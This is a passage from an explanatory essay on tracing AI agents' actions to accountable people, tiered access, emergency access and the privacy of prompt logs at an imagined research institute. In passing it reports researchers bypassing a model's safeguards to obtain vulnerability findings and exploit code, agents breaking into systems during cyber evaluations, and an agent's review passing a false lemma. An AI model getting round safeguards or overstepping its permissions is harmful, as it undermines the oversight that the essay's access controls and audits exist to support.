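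*Provable Authority* (2026) describes proposals to build such a scheme on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many app permissions and "sign in with" buttons. It also mentions a proposal for each running AI system to carry an identifier linked to an accountable party. The identifier would work somewhat like a number plate. A stranger who sees an agent misbehave could report it, and someone with access to the register could look up who answers for the agent. The identifier would do little about an agent that creates a false identity, unless services refuse agents without a valid one.

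Agents also need limits on the permissions they can pass on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of this research, explains that cryptography can prevent a permission from growing as one agent hands it to another. Sub-agent A2 could then give its own helper access to one training file, but not to the weights. However, a model may choose which permissions to hand over, and it could choose badly within those limits.

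Some harmful actions consist of steps that are harmless on their own. An agent might need to read patient records and send emails, but it shouldn't email the records to a stranger. One system in the review, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions.

Withdrawing permission is harder when people share an agent. If two engineers have authorised the same testing agent and one of them leaves, a design called VERA keeps the agent available as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. This is convenient, but the log must record whose authority the agent used for each action. Otherwise, as with a shared account, the action can't be traced to one person.

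*Provable Authority* proposes checking agents against the same record of authority an organisation keeps for its human staff. The check happens each time an agent relies on its authority, and an agent that passes gets a single-use credential. If the institute removed an engineer from its list on Friday evening, her agents would fail their next check, whereas with an ordinary long-lasting login they might keep working all weekend.

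The protocol also sets aside part of a limit before an agent acts. Suppose the engineer may use 100 hours of computing time, and two of her sub-agents each request 60 hours at the same moment. Each request is within the limit, but together they exceed it. The system reserves 60 hours for one sub-agent and then refuses the other.

These designs would be useful inside a single institution, and more so when agents act on other organisations' systems. But a valid credential shows only that someone authorised the agent, not that they understood what it would do. A malicious engineer can also issue a credential as easily as an honest engineer can.

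### Thirteen million lines

Sometimes a log links AI agents' work to a person who could not have read it all. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, the first complete proof of the theorem to be checked by computer. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the only mathematical input from people was an occasional high-level instruction from one researcher, Tianyi Peng. At ten seconds a line, Peng would need about 18 years of full-time work to read the proof.

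Peng can still vouch for the result because the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A person needs only to read the one-line statement of the theorem and to trust the checker and the three standard axioms the proof relies on. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

Agreement among the agents would have been a much weaker guarantee. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, records that on the last day one agent's review passed a false lemma before another agent found a counterexample. The platform had also checked the theorems one at a time, so an independent recheck covered all 29,511 theorems used in the final proof.

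Very little other work can be checked this well. Nobody can write one line that means "the model still refuses dangerous questions" and have a computer prove it. Suppose the institute's agents make 40,000 changes to the training data, 40 of them harmful, and the engineer reads 300 chosen at random. She has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the harmful changes.

It would be reasonable to ask her, before the agents start, to write down how she will check their work instead of reading it all. If she plans to check only a small sample and run a few tests, the agents should have narrower permissions. For instance, they might be allowed to add training examples but need a person's approval to delete any that teach the model to refuse. She would then answer for the goal, the permissions, the checks and the decision to go ahead, all of which she could have fully understood.

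It also has to be clear who directed the agents. In its announcement, Anthropic credits Peng with the instructions, while according to the timeline, a small team started the run and people occasionally commented on priorities. The difference hardly matters for a correct proof, but after an accident, a reviewer would want to know who gave each instruction. The number of agents is also growing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof.

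### Tracing an action is different from assigning blame

Tracing shows whose authority set off an action, but blame depends on what that person knew and could have done differently. In the nerve agent example, the log leads to the engineer, but she may have given a careful instruction that agent A garbled, or an administrator may have let the agents edit safety examples when the task didn't require it. Because every chain of instructions starts with an operator, she could easily become the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for failures she had little control over.

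"The agent did it" is a poor excuse, though, for someone who gave an agent broad permissions and never checked the results. Thompson's point about executives who plead ignorance applies to her too. She is also to blame if she worded the goal vaguely, hoping the agent would do something she wasn't allowed to do herself. A reviewer should therefore consider what her instructions were likely to lead to, as well as what she literally asked for.

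In Louisville, the trace led from the account to the detective and then to the DEA agent who had run the searches, but the three people the police punished had not run them. The police disciplined the detective for sharing the password and a lieutenant for giving the detective inappropriate guidance. They also demoted an assistant chief for disobeying direct orders and not giving the police chief relevant information. The DEA did not dispute the findings but defended its agents' duty to enforce federal law.

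After the break-ins during its tests, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which a review looks for causes and fixes instead of culprits. This approach suits an engineer whose agent misunderstood a reasonable goal, because she has no reason to hide what happened, but it would be a bad way to treat an officer who borrowed a colleague's login to follow an ex-wife.

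## How much flexibility does a list of names cost?

Restricting who may use an AI system can stop legitimate work, and staff who can't get access in time often find another way in. One very broad restriction was the US order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace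 Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

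On June 26 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let organisations listed in an annex to his letter use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US institutions were on it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

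The government can bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the government has set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary.

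### Knowing who the users are

Anthropic cut off Americans whom the order allowed to use the models, because it couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. But it had little reason to prepare for such an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had consistently not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A company also can't know hundreds of millions of customers the way the imaginary research institute can know its 1,000 staff.

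The institute could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it learns that someone has stolen a contractor's password, but not which contractor's. If it knows which accounts belong to contractors, it can suspend those within minutes while everyone else keeps working. If contractors and employees share logins, it has to suspend everyone. A list of names makes an institution more flexible in this respect. The institute could test itself once a year by choosing a question, such as which users belong to a partner university, and checking whether it can answer within Anthropic's 90 minutes.

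Better records would not have made the order sensible, because it would still have let any American who meant harm use the model. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Even if Anthropic had known every customer's nationality, Legion would have had to take the model away from those developers.

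Nationality is also hard to apply as a test. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that US export rules on sharing technology with foreigners treat green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum like citizens. A manager who sorted staff by passport in a hurry would probably exclude some people the rules allow.

The June 26 exemptions were better because they depended on who the user was. For a few days, approved organisations could use the less guarded Mythos 5 while nobody could use the safer Fable 5. So a list can allow access that a government or an employer would not grant to everyone. But Lutnick approved organisations, not individuals, so each organisation still had to decide which of its staff should have access to the model.

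Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow the fixing of software flaws and "push workarounds into less transparent channels" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Hospitals have a lot of experience with such workarounds.

### Passwords on sticky notes

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed 299 Hebrew-speaking medical staff in 2014 for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. Of these, 73.6% said a colleague had at some point given them a login for the medical records system, including all 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 57.5% of the nurses.

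The survey doesn't establish that three quarters of medical staff share logins. It reached about 2,500 people by email and Facebook, and those who had borrowed a login may have been more likely to answer. If none of the people who didn't answer had ever borrowed one, the true share would be only about 9%.

Among interns, 83% said they had borrowed a login because they needed the system for work but had no account, compared with 33% of everyone else. Israeli medical students can change departments as often as every week, and registration is slow, so they may start work before their account exists. Overly narrow permissions were a reason for 69% of interns and 24% of the others. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses borrowed fewer logins partly because their duties are more precisely defined, which makes it easier to give them the right permissions. Strict permissions may therefore cause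 less trouble than permissions that don't fit the job.

Hassidim and colleagues also warn that stronger login checks could make matters worse. Staff may leave a smart card out for colleagues just as they leave a password, or go back to paper to avoid a fingerprint reader. This limits how well hardware keys can help to trace an action to a person, because a key makes lending a login less convenient but still leaves the intern without an account.

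For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, mostly to see how they got round security rules. Whole hospital units shared a password taped to the device. Emergency supply rooms had the lock code written on the door in case a colleague forgot it when a patient needed help. One doctor, whose dictation system timed out after five minutes, estimated spending almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day logging in. At another hospital, the most junior person on the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent timeouts.

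Strict identification can also put the wrong name in a record. A large city hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on death certificates, but the scanner worked for only one doctor, so that doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients.

Koppel and colleagues collected examples but did not measure how common each one was, and hospitals differ. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021) reports no observed cases of login sharing. Most of the staff interviewed denied sharing logins, though five members of the support team knew that it happened. Staff had a reason to deny it, since it broke hospital policy.

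Rules that nobody can follow are also unfair to the people who break them. *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (2025) describes a hospital that allowed only permanent staff to hold "the keys", but put casual nurses in charge of a ward when it needed to. One casual nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong. The hospital got its wards staffed, and if there was an incident it could blame the nurse for breaking the policy. An AI institute could end up blaming an engineer in the same way for borrowing a login to meet a deadline its managers had set.

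### Unapproved AI at work

Staff who can't get access to the institute's model can also use somebody else's. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study that the University of Melbourne led with the consultancy KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked workers in 47 countries about this sort of behaviour. Businesses ran or commissioned several other surveys, including those in Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* and the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*.

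| Reported by | Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne, with KPMG | Over 32,000 workers, late 2024 to early 2025 | Almost half admitted using AI inappropriately at work |
| Fierce Healthcare | Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools for healthcare | 518 health workers, December 2025 | 17% had used an unauthorised tool |
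| HRD | Lenovo, a computer maker | 6,000 staff of large organisations, December 2025 and January 2026 | Up to a third used AI without the IT department's oversight |
| Journal of Accountancy | Cybernews, a security news site | Over 1,000 US employees | 59% used unapproved AI, including 93% of executives and senior managers |

The results vary so much partly because the surveys asked different questions. "Inappropriate" use, for example, covers more than unapproved tools. The results also call for caution because some sponsors sell approved AI, computers or advice, and may gain when employers worry about unapproved AI. On the other hand, some employees presumably didn't admit to unapproved use, which would make the figures too low. The surveys are good evidence that unapproved use is common in ordinary workplaces, but not of exactly how common it is.

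In Wolters Kluwer's survey (2026), 45% of the doctors and other care providers who had used unapproved tools said they did so mainly to work faster. About a third of users mentioned a lack of approved tools, or approved tools that couldn't do what they needed, according to the research firm EMARKETER. In a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the employer offered no approved option (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026).

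These answers suggest that employers should quickly offer a good approved tool. They don't prove that slow approval causes the problem, because none of these figures compares strict employers with relaxed ones.

A chemist who has to wait two weeks for the institute's model might paste unpublished results into a public chatbot instead, and the institute would have no log of it. An engineer who can't get the helpful-only version would find it harder to work around the rule, because no ordinary chatbot is a substitute, although some free models come closer. The rule is easiest to work around where it was least necessary. Slow approval may therefore reduce safety when it applies to ordinary questions, but it mostly just delays work when it applies to the most dangerous actions.

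### Making approval cheaper

For low-risk actions, the institute can keep most of its flexibility by using role-based access, so that a new chemist never needs to borrow a login. Access also has to keep up with staff who change roles often. Residents in the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied moved to a new service every 30 days, yet coworkers still consulted them about former patients whose records they could no longer open. A few weeks of overlap would have helped, and the institute could let a scientist who changes projects keep the old project's access for a month.

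It can then require names for a few dangerous actions, such as fine-tuning the model or copying its weights. That adds ten engineers to the four system administrators and the safety officer, for a list of 15 people.

Renewing approvals regularly takes little work when the list is short. If a manager spends 15 minutes renewing each approval every six months, a list of 15 people takes 7.5 hours a year. Renewing approvals for all 600 scientists on the same schedule would take 300 hours a year. Where possible, an approval should expire when the project ends, with a reminder beforehand, because an engineer who loses access in the last week of a project has a strong reason to borrow a colleague's login.

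Unlike a password, an approval can expire without making anyone memorise anything new. A medical informatics officer told Koppel and colleagues that routine password expiry forces everyone to write their password down. Another doctor described physicians who visit a hospital once a month and can spend as long at the help desk resetting an expired password as they spend with patients.

Deputies help keep work going during holidays and illness. Suppose two people must approve each copy of the weights, and each of them is away on 10% of working days. If absences are unrelated, requests stall on about 19% of days because at least one of the two is away. If each has a deputy who is away equally often, requests stall only when a person and their deputy are both away, which happens on about 2% of days.

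The institute should choose the deputies in advance, give them their own logins and put their names on the list. Similarly, if experienced casual nurses were going to run wards anyway, the hospital could have approved them individually to hold the keys. The nurses would then not have had to break the rules to do their jobs.

A list would be more flexible if staff could pass permissions on. In *Capability Exchange*, Qin, Freebairn and Smith (2013) describe a prototype they built for a medical records system, which lets one user hand a permission to another. They built it after clinicians complained that strict software had removed the informality they relied on to get their work done. At the institute, an engineer going on leave could lend a colleague the right to edit one training file for a week, and the log would contain both names. This would be much better than lending a password. For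 the most dangerous actions, though, an approver should also have to agree, since otherwise two friends could extend the list by themselves.

### Emergency access

Even with deputies, an emergency may come when nobody on the list is available. Hassidim and colleagues suggest giving every role in a medical records system an extra option that grants maximum privileges for a single action. The system would immediately notify a senior doctor or the privacy officer, who would review the action afterwards. Junior staff could then make an urgent, lifesaving decision without tricking the system. Hospitals often call this "break-glass" access.

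Suppose a hospital phones the institute at 2 a.m. because the latest version of the model has begun to recommend dangerous doses. The scientist on duty isn't one of the ten engineers, but she needs to restore last week's version. She logs in as herself, selects emergency access and types a one-line reason. For the next 30 minutes, the software lets her restore an earlier version and do nothing else. It also alerts an approver and their deputy. The next working day, someone who wasn't involved compares the log with her reason and records whether the access was justified.

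Flock's planned rule for searches without a case code is similar, and the California audits show what to avoid. Staff will learn that the emergency button is the fastest way in if nobody reviews the emergencies. But if reviewers punish every honest mistake, staff will be afraid to press it and will phone a colleague for a password instead. The institute should therefore tell staff in advance that it won't punish reasonable decisions that turn out to be wrong.

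It should also count how often people use emergency access. Twenty emergencies a month would probably mean that the normal process is too slow or that some people are abusing the exception. The reasons in the log would help show which.

Emergency access should not cover copying the weights or using the helpful-only version, because a review the next morning can't undo the harm. It's also hard to imagine an emergency that requires either within minutes. But anyone on duty should be able to switch the model off without approval, since a delay could kill a patient and the institute would lose some hours of work if the shutdown proved needless.

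### A scheme for 1,000 staff

The institute could combine these ideas in four tiers.

| Tier | What it allows | Who has it | Approval needed | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using a simple writing assistant | All 1,000 staff | None | When they leave |
| 2 | Asking the powerful model questions | 600 scientists, by role | None beyond the job itself | A month after they change roles |
| 3 | Fine-tuning, deployment, editing the system prompt, using the helpful-only version | Ten engineers and the safety officer, by name and for specified actions | One approver | At the end of the project, or after six months |
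| 4 | Copying the weights | Four system administrators, by name | Two approvers each time | When the copy is complete |

The payroll clerks who wanted help with letters get it at once, and the scientists can ask questions from their first day. The approvers focus mostly on 15 people.

Without tiers, the institute might send every request to two approvers. If staff make 40 requests a week and each approver spends 15 minutes on each one, approvals take 40 × 2 × 15 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a week, half of a full-time job. If each request takes one working day to come back, requesters also wait a combined 40 working days every week, though they can usually do something else in the meantime.

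Now suppose that 28 of the 40 requests come from scientists who only want to ask the model questions for a new project. Under the scheme, they no longer need to ask. Another ten requests belong in tier 3 and need one approver, and the remaining two belong in tier 4 and need two. Since each approval takes a quarter of an hour, the weekly total in hours is

(2*a* + *b*) / 4,

where *a* is the number of requests that need two approvers and *b* is the number that need one. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, the approvers spend 3.5 hours a week instead of 20.

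The institute should spend some of the saved time checking how the scientists used the model. If a reviewer picks four of the 28 projects at random each week and spends 15 minutes on each, the total rises to 4.5 hours. This check is weak protection against a rare problem. If an approver would have been right to refuse one in every 1,000 of these requests, about three such projects would go ahead every two years, and the reviewer would have a one in seven chance of picking each of them. The institute can accept that risk for ordinary questions, where the model still refuses dangerous requests and the log covers everyone, but not for copies of the weights.

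Busy approvers will tend to drift towards spending two minutes on each of the 40 requests instead of 15. This would take the two approvers less than three hours a week in total, and nobody would have to design any tiers. But two minutes is barely enough to read a request, let alone to ask whether this engineer needs this access, so the institute should check how long approvals take. Moving routine requests out of the queue gives approvers time to consider the rest properly.

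The numbers are invented, and a real institution should count its own requests for a month before it sets the tiers. A laboratory that fine-tunes models all day might have 200 tier 3 requests a week, which would take 50 hours even with one approver per request. It would need to approve each engineer for a whole project and have the software block or flag any run outside that project.

### The chief executive's access

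The institute's director should start in tier 1, or in tier 2 if the director also does research. Seniority doesn't justify more access, and it doesn't make people more careful with AI. In the Cybernews survey, executives and senior managers were much more likely than employees in general to use unapproved tools.

If the director asks for tier 3 or tier 4 access, the usual approvers are in a difficult position because they work for the director. The request should always need two approvers. One could be the head of security, who understands the system, and the other should be a board member whom the director can't dismiss. The board member doesn't need to know how fine-tuning works to ask what the access is for and why one of the ten engineers can't do the job instead. The second question will often have no good answer. If the director makes four requests a year, the approvers will spend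 two hours on them.

An outside auditor should review what the director does with the access and report to the board. The director shouldn't be able to choose the auditor, edit the log or change the list of operators. If the director uses emergency access, the alert should go to the board member as well as to the staff on duty.

A director who can't fine-tune the model can still tell an engineer to do it, and the log would then contain only the engineer's name. Each tier 3 and tier 4 request should therefore record who asked for the work and who will do it, and any request that began with the director should go to the same two approvers.

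## What happens to the privacy of the people named?

The four-tier scheme would give the research institute a log of the questions that 600 scientists ask its model. The log helps catch misuse, but anyone who reads it also learns a great deal about the scientists.

### What a prompt log contains

A door log records a name, a door and a time, such as a chemist entering the laboratory at 9:10. The model's log for the same week might show that she asked about a reaction she should have learned as a student, pasted in the results of an experiment she had spoiled, drafted an angry email to her supervisor that she never sent, and asked whether her epilepsy medicine was safe during pregnancy. From that last question, her manager could learn that she was pregnant before her family did.

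Banning personal questions would remove only the last of these, because the rest are about her work. The institute also benefits when she asks them. If she expects her manager to read every question, she may keep quiet and spoil the next experiment too.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, rank what employers monitor by how invasive it is. Thoughts, feelings and bodily states, including the content of personal emails, are the most invasive to monitor. A person's body and location come next, followed by task performance, such as typing speed. A door log belongs in the middle category and a prompt log in the most invasive one. The ranking is a proposal rather than an experimental result, but it fits the chemist's case.

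AI agents add to the problem because a useful log of an agent's work includes whatever the agent read. If the chemist lets an agent sort her inbox, the log may contain a letter from her doctor and emails from colleagues who have never used the model.

### The sales engineer's messages

The closest European ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest. His employer had him set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and banned all personal use of its computers. In early July 2007, it circulated a notice saying that it had dismissed a colleague, partly for using the internet and phone privately, and that it would monitor misconduct. Bărbulescu signed the notice sometime between July 3 and 13. From July 5, the company recorded his messages in real time.

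On July 13 the company asked him why he was using its internet connection and Messenger for personal purposes. It attached charts showing that he used the internet more than his colleagues. He replied that he used Messenger only for work. Within an hour, the company confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on August 1.

The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a smaller panel of the European court found no violation of his rights. The court's Grand Chamber disagreed, holding that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence, partly because they never established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might read his messages. He knew about the ban on personal use, but he couldn't tell from it that someone would read them. The court added that the ban didn't extinguish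 his rights, since "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

The judgment allows employers to monitor employees under certain conditions. National courts should ask whether the employee had clear notice before the monitoring began, how much the employer recorded, and how many people saw the results. They should also ask what reasons the employer had, whether something less intrusive would have worked, what consequences the employee faced, and what safeguards existed. An employer needs a stronger reason to read the content of messages than to record their flow.

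The reason for monitoring people also has to be real. One Romanian court had cited the risks of damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and leaked trade secrets, but nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. The institute has a real reason to keep the full text of requests to its helpful-only model, because one answer could help somebody build a weapon. It would struggle to justify keeping every letter that a payroll clerk drafts with the writing assistant.

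Bărbulescu was writing to other people, and a court might treat questions to a machine differently. But the European Court of Human Rights noted that similar protection covers information from monitoring someone's internet use, which is closer to a prompt log. The convention the court applies binds only the Council of Europe's member states, so the ruling doesn't protect an engineer at an AI laboratory in California.

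### Who looked at my record?

The people an operator looks up have privacy interests too, and they may want the operator's name. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this conflict in *Pankki S* (2023). J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had opened his customer records several times in late 2013. The bank had dismissed him by May 2018, when he asked it who had looked, when and why. He made the request four days after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply.

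The bank explained the reason but withheld the names. J.M. had advised a customer whose debtor shared J.M.'s surname, so the bank's auditors had checked for a conflict of interest and ruled it out. Finland's data protection authority sided with the bank because it considered the log to be data about the employees, not about J.M.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that J.M. had a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, which would help him check whether they were lawful. A log also shows how often staff looked, which the court said helps to test whether the stated purpose is the true one. But the names were the employees' own personal data. The GDPR lets people find out who has received their data, but the court held that employees following their employer's instructions don't count as recipients. J.M. could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights,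 and even then the bank would have to take the employees' rights into account.

J.M. doubted the bank's account of why it had instructed the employees, but he hadn't alleged that they acted without instructions. The court answered that he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the bank.

This is a sensible compromise when staff are doing their jobs, because any complaint is then against the institution. It works less well when an employee is snooping. An official who looks up his ex-wife isn't following instructions, so the court's reason for shielding the bank's staff doesn't apply, but she can't tell that, except perhaps from the dates and times of the searches. Hundreds of searches, many in the middle of the night, would alarm most people even without a name attached, and would give a regulator a starting point for an investigation.

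Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files* describes a newer, more generous approach under which people who request the log of searches about them also get the employee's name, with exceptions. They don't get records of when staff arrived at work, since entering a building doesn't show that an employee opened anybody's file.

The EU court added that J.M.'s status as an employee made no difference. So an engineer in the EU could presumably use the same right to find out when and why a reviewer had opened her prompts. The institute should log its reviewers' searches as carefully as everyone else's.

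### What monitoring does to people

Employees might accept some loss of privacy if monitoring clearly improved how people work or behave. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, provide little evidence that it does. Ravid and colleagues combined 73 samples with 17,512 people, and their figures here come from a 2020 draft. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The table gives correlations with monitoring, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals.

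| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Overall performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | Not included |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour | Not included | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

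These effects are small, except for the sense of invaded privacy. Monitoring accounts for 1% to 4% of the differences in stress, depending on which estimate is right. Neither team found a clear gain in overall performance, though Ravid and colleagues found a small gain (0.11) in performance on specific tasks.

Monitored employees broke rules slightly more often, which gives some reason to doubt that a log will deter misuse. But the result comes from only 11 samples with about 2,800 people, and relies on employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers. Only one of these studies took place in a laboratory. In the others, some employers may have introduced monitoring because their staff were already breaking rules.

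Half of the studies in this meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and the field studies come disproportionately from call centres, where employers monitor how fast people work. The institute would monitor for serious misuse, which may bother its staff less than having their speed tracked. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 in studies where the system gave employees feedback, and −0.02 in studies where it didn't. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but the gap is a good reason to keep managers from using the misuse log in performance reviews.

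Explaining the monitoring to staff is fair, and may be legally required under Bărbulescu, but it may not make them less anxious. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed more than 360 blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. Workers under more monitoring reported more stress, whether they thought its purpose was to control them or to help them, and whether or not they had an influential works council (a body that represents employees inside a company). One survey of production workers can't rule out a benefit for scientists, though.

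Surveys like these can't establish causation, so Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, ran an experiment. They gave 200 American employees tasks to do, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The half who were told this cheated more, and were more likely to say that whoever ran the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Monitored participants cheated less if the experimenters treated them fairly, such as by speaking to them respectfully and paying a promised reward.

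That article is written for managers and gives no effect sizes, so its result can't go into the table. The team's academic paper, *Stripped of agency* (2023), appeared in the *Journal of Management*. Cheating on a researcher's task is also very different from stealing a model's weights.

The experiment seems to contradict the hospital trial, in which a warning email nearly eliminated repeat snooping, but that email concerned one act the employee had just committed. Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted monitoring can deter specific misconduct, such as theft by restaurant workers, but worry about surveillance in general. Both results support watching a few dangerous actions closely over watching everybody all the time. None of these studies tested whether named authorisation counteracts the loss of responsibility, but it might, since an engineer who has personally signed for a fine-tuning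 run can't easily believe that somebody else answers for it.

### The dispute over Flock's logs

When a police agency shares its plate readers through Flock, officers elsewhere can search them, and Flock gives the agency a log of those searches. In December 2025 the company removed the officers' names, the plates they searched for and their typed reasons from this network log. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that a Flock vice-president told customers the change was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

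One of the redacted entries shows that somebody at the US Postal Inspection Service searched 54,164 cameras on November 17, 2025. It gives a case number but not who ran the search or which car they were looking for. Agencies can no longer check each other's officers, though they can evidently still identify their own, since Georgia's police did so in their audits the following summer.

Anyone can type a plate into Have I Been Flocked, the website van Pelt writes for. The woman near Atlanta used it to discover her ex-boyfriend's searches. Flock makes the serious argument that a drug trafficker could also use it to learn that detectives were interested in a car and who those detectives were.

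Critics reply that Flock broke a promise and ended outside checking. In June 2025 its chief executive had written that every search and its reason would stay permanently in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras an officer searched. City councils may have approved contracts on that understanding, and van Pelt argues that the change is a material breach of those contracts.

Van Pelt also shows what outsiders could see in the old logs. One Georgia sheriff's deputy had made 691 searches for only 36 plates, and had looked up one of those plates 205 times over 124 days. The reason she gave most often was "Case". She had been charged over her searches but not convicted when van Pelt wrote. Her own sheriff had asked for the investigation, so her arrest can't be credited to the website, and van Pelt concedes that suspicious patterns are easier to see after an arrest. But reporters and victims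 have uncovered other cases from public logs. Now that the logs omit both names and plates, nobody outside the agency can tell whether 205 searches came from one deputy repeatedly looking up the same car or from many deputies working on separate cases.

Flock's reasons justify keeping names and plates from the public while an investigation is active. They are much weaker reasons for withholding that information from other police agencies, which handle sensitive information every day, or for removing it permanently when a delay would protect the investigation. The main safeguards Flock announced in August 2026, such as compulsory misuse alerts, case codes and lockouts, strengthen an agency's checks on its own officers but do little to help a town find out who elsewhere has been searching its cameras.

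### Pseudonyms

Flock could have replaced each officer's name and each plate number with a code instead of deleting names. Another agency would then see that user 7F had searched 205 times for plate Q, and could ask user 7F's employer to explain. The same method would suit a case like J.M.'s, where the bank could have told him, without naming anybody, whether one colleague had opened his records ten times or ten colleagues had each opened them once.

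At the institute, each scientist would get a random code, and a separate table would match codes to names. The people who review the log would not have the table. If user 212 did something alarming, a reviewer would ask the table's keeper for the name and record the reason for asking.

The codes have to be random, because a code made by running a plate through a public hash function can be traced back to the plate. A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a fixed string of characters and is very hard to reverse. But there are only about 78 billion possible plates with seven letters or digits, so a computer that tries ten billion a second can hash them all in eight seconds and look up the match. Hashing the names of 1,000 staff would take no noticeable time.

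Even random codes can fail if people can match them to other information. Flock's public portals used to give each officer a unique code, and Have I Been Flocked worked out the names behind them. According to van Pelt, Flock and police departments then replaced every code with "redacted". The institute would have a similar problem. If a prompt reveals which of 20 equally large departments a scientist works in, that narrows 600 scientists to 30. If the prompt was sent at night and only a tenth of those 30 work nights, three are left, and a mention of a sick child may identify the scientist. Pseudonyms would be almost useless for hiding the safety officer, who may be the only person using the helpful-only model.

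Giving everyone a new code each month would make profiles harder to build, but it would also hide slow misuse, because an officer who followed an ex-wife for a year would look like 12 different people.

### Recording less, and for less time

The institute could log actions without their content. The log would show that a scientist sent the model 40 questions on Tuesday and connected it to a database, but not what the questions were. This would fully protect the pregnant chemist's privacy. It works well for fine-tuning and copying weights, where the action itself matters, but badly for queries, because a question about making a virus more transmissible would look the same in the log as one about a vaccine.

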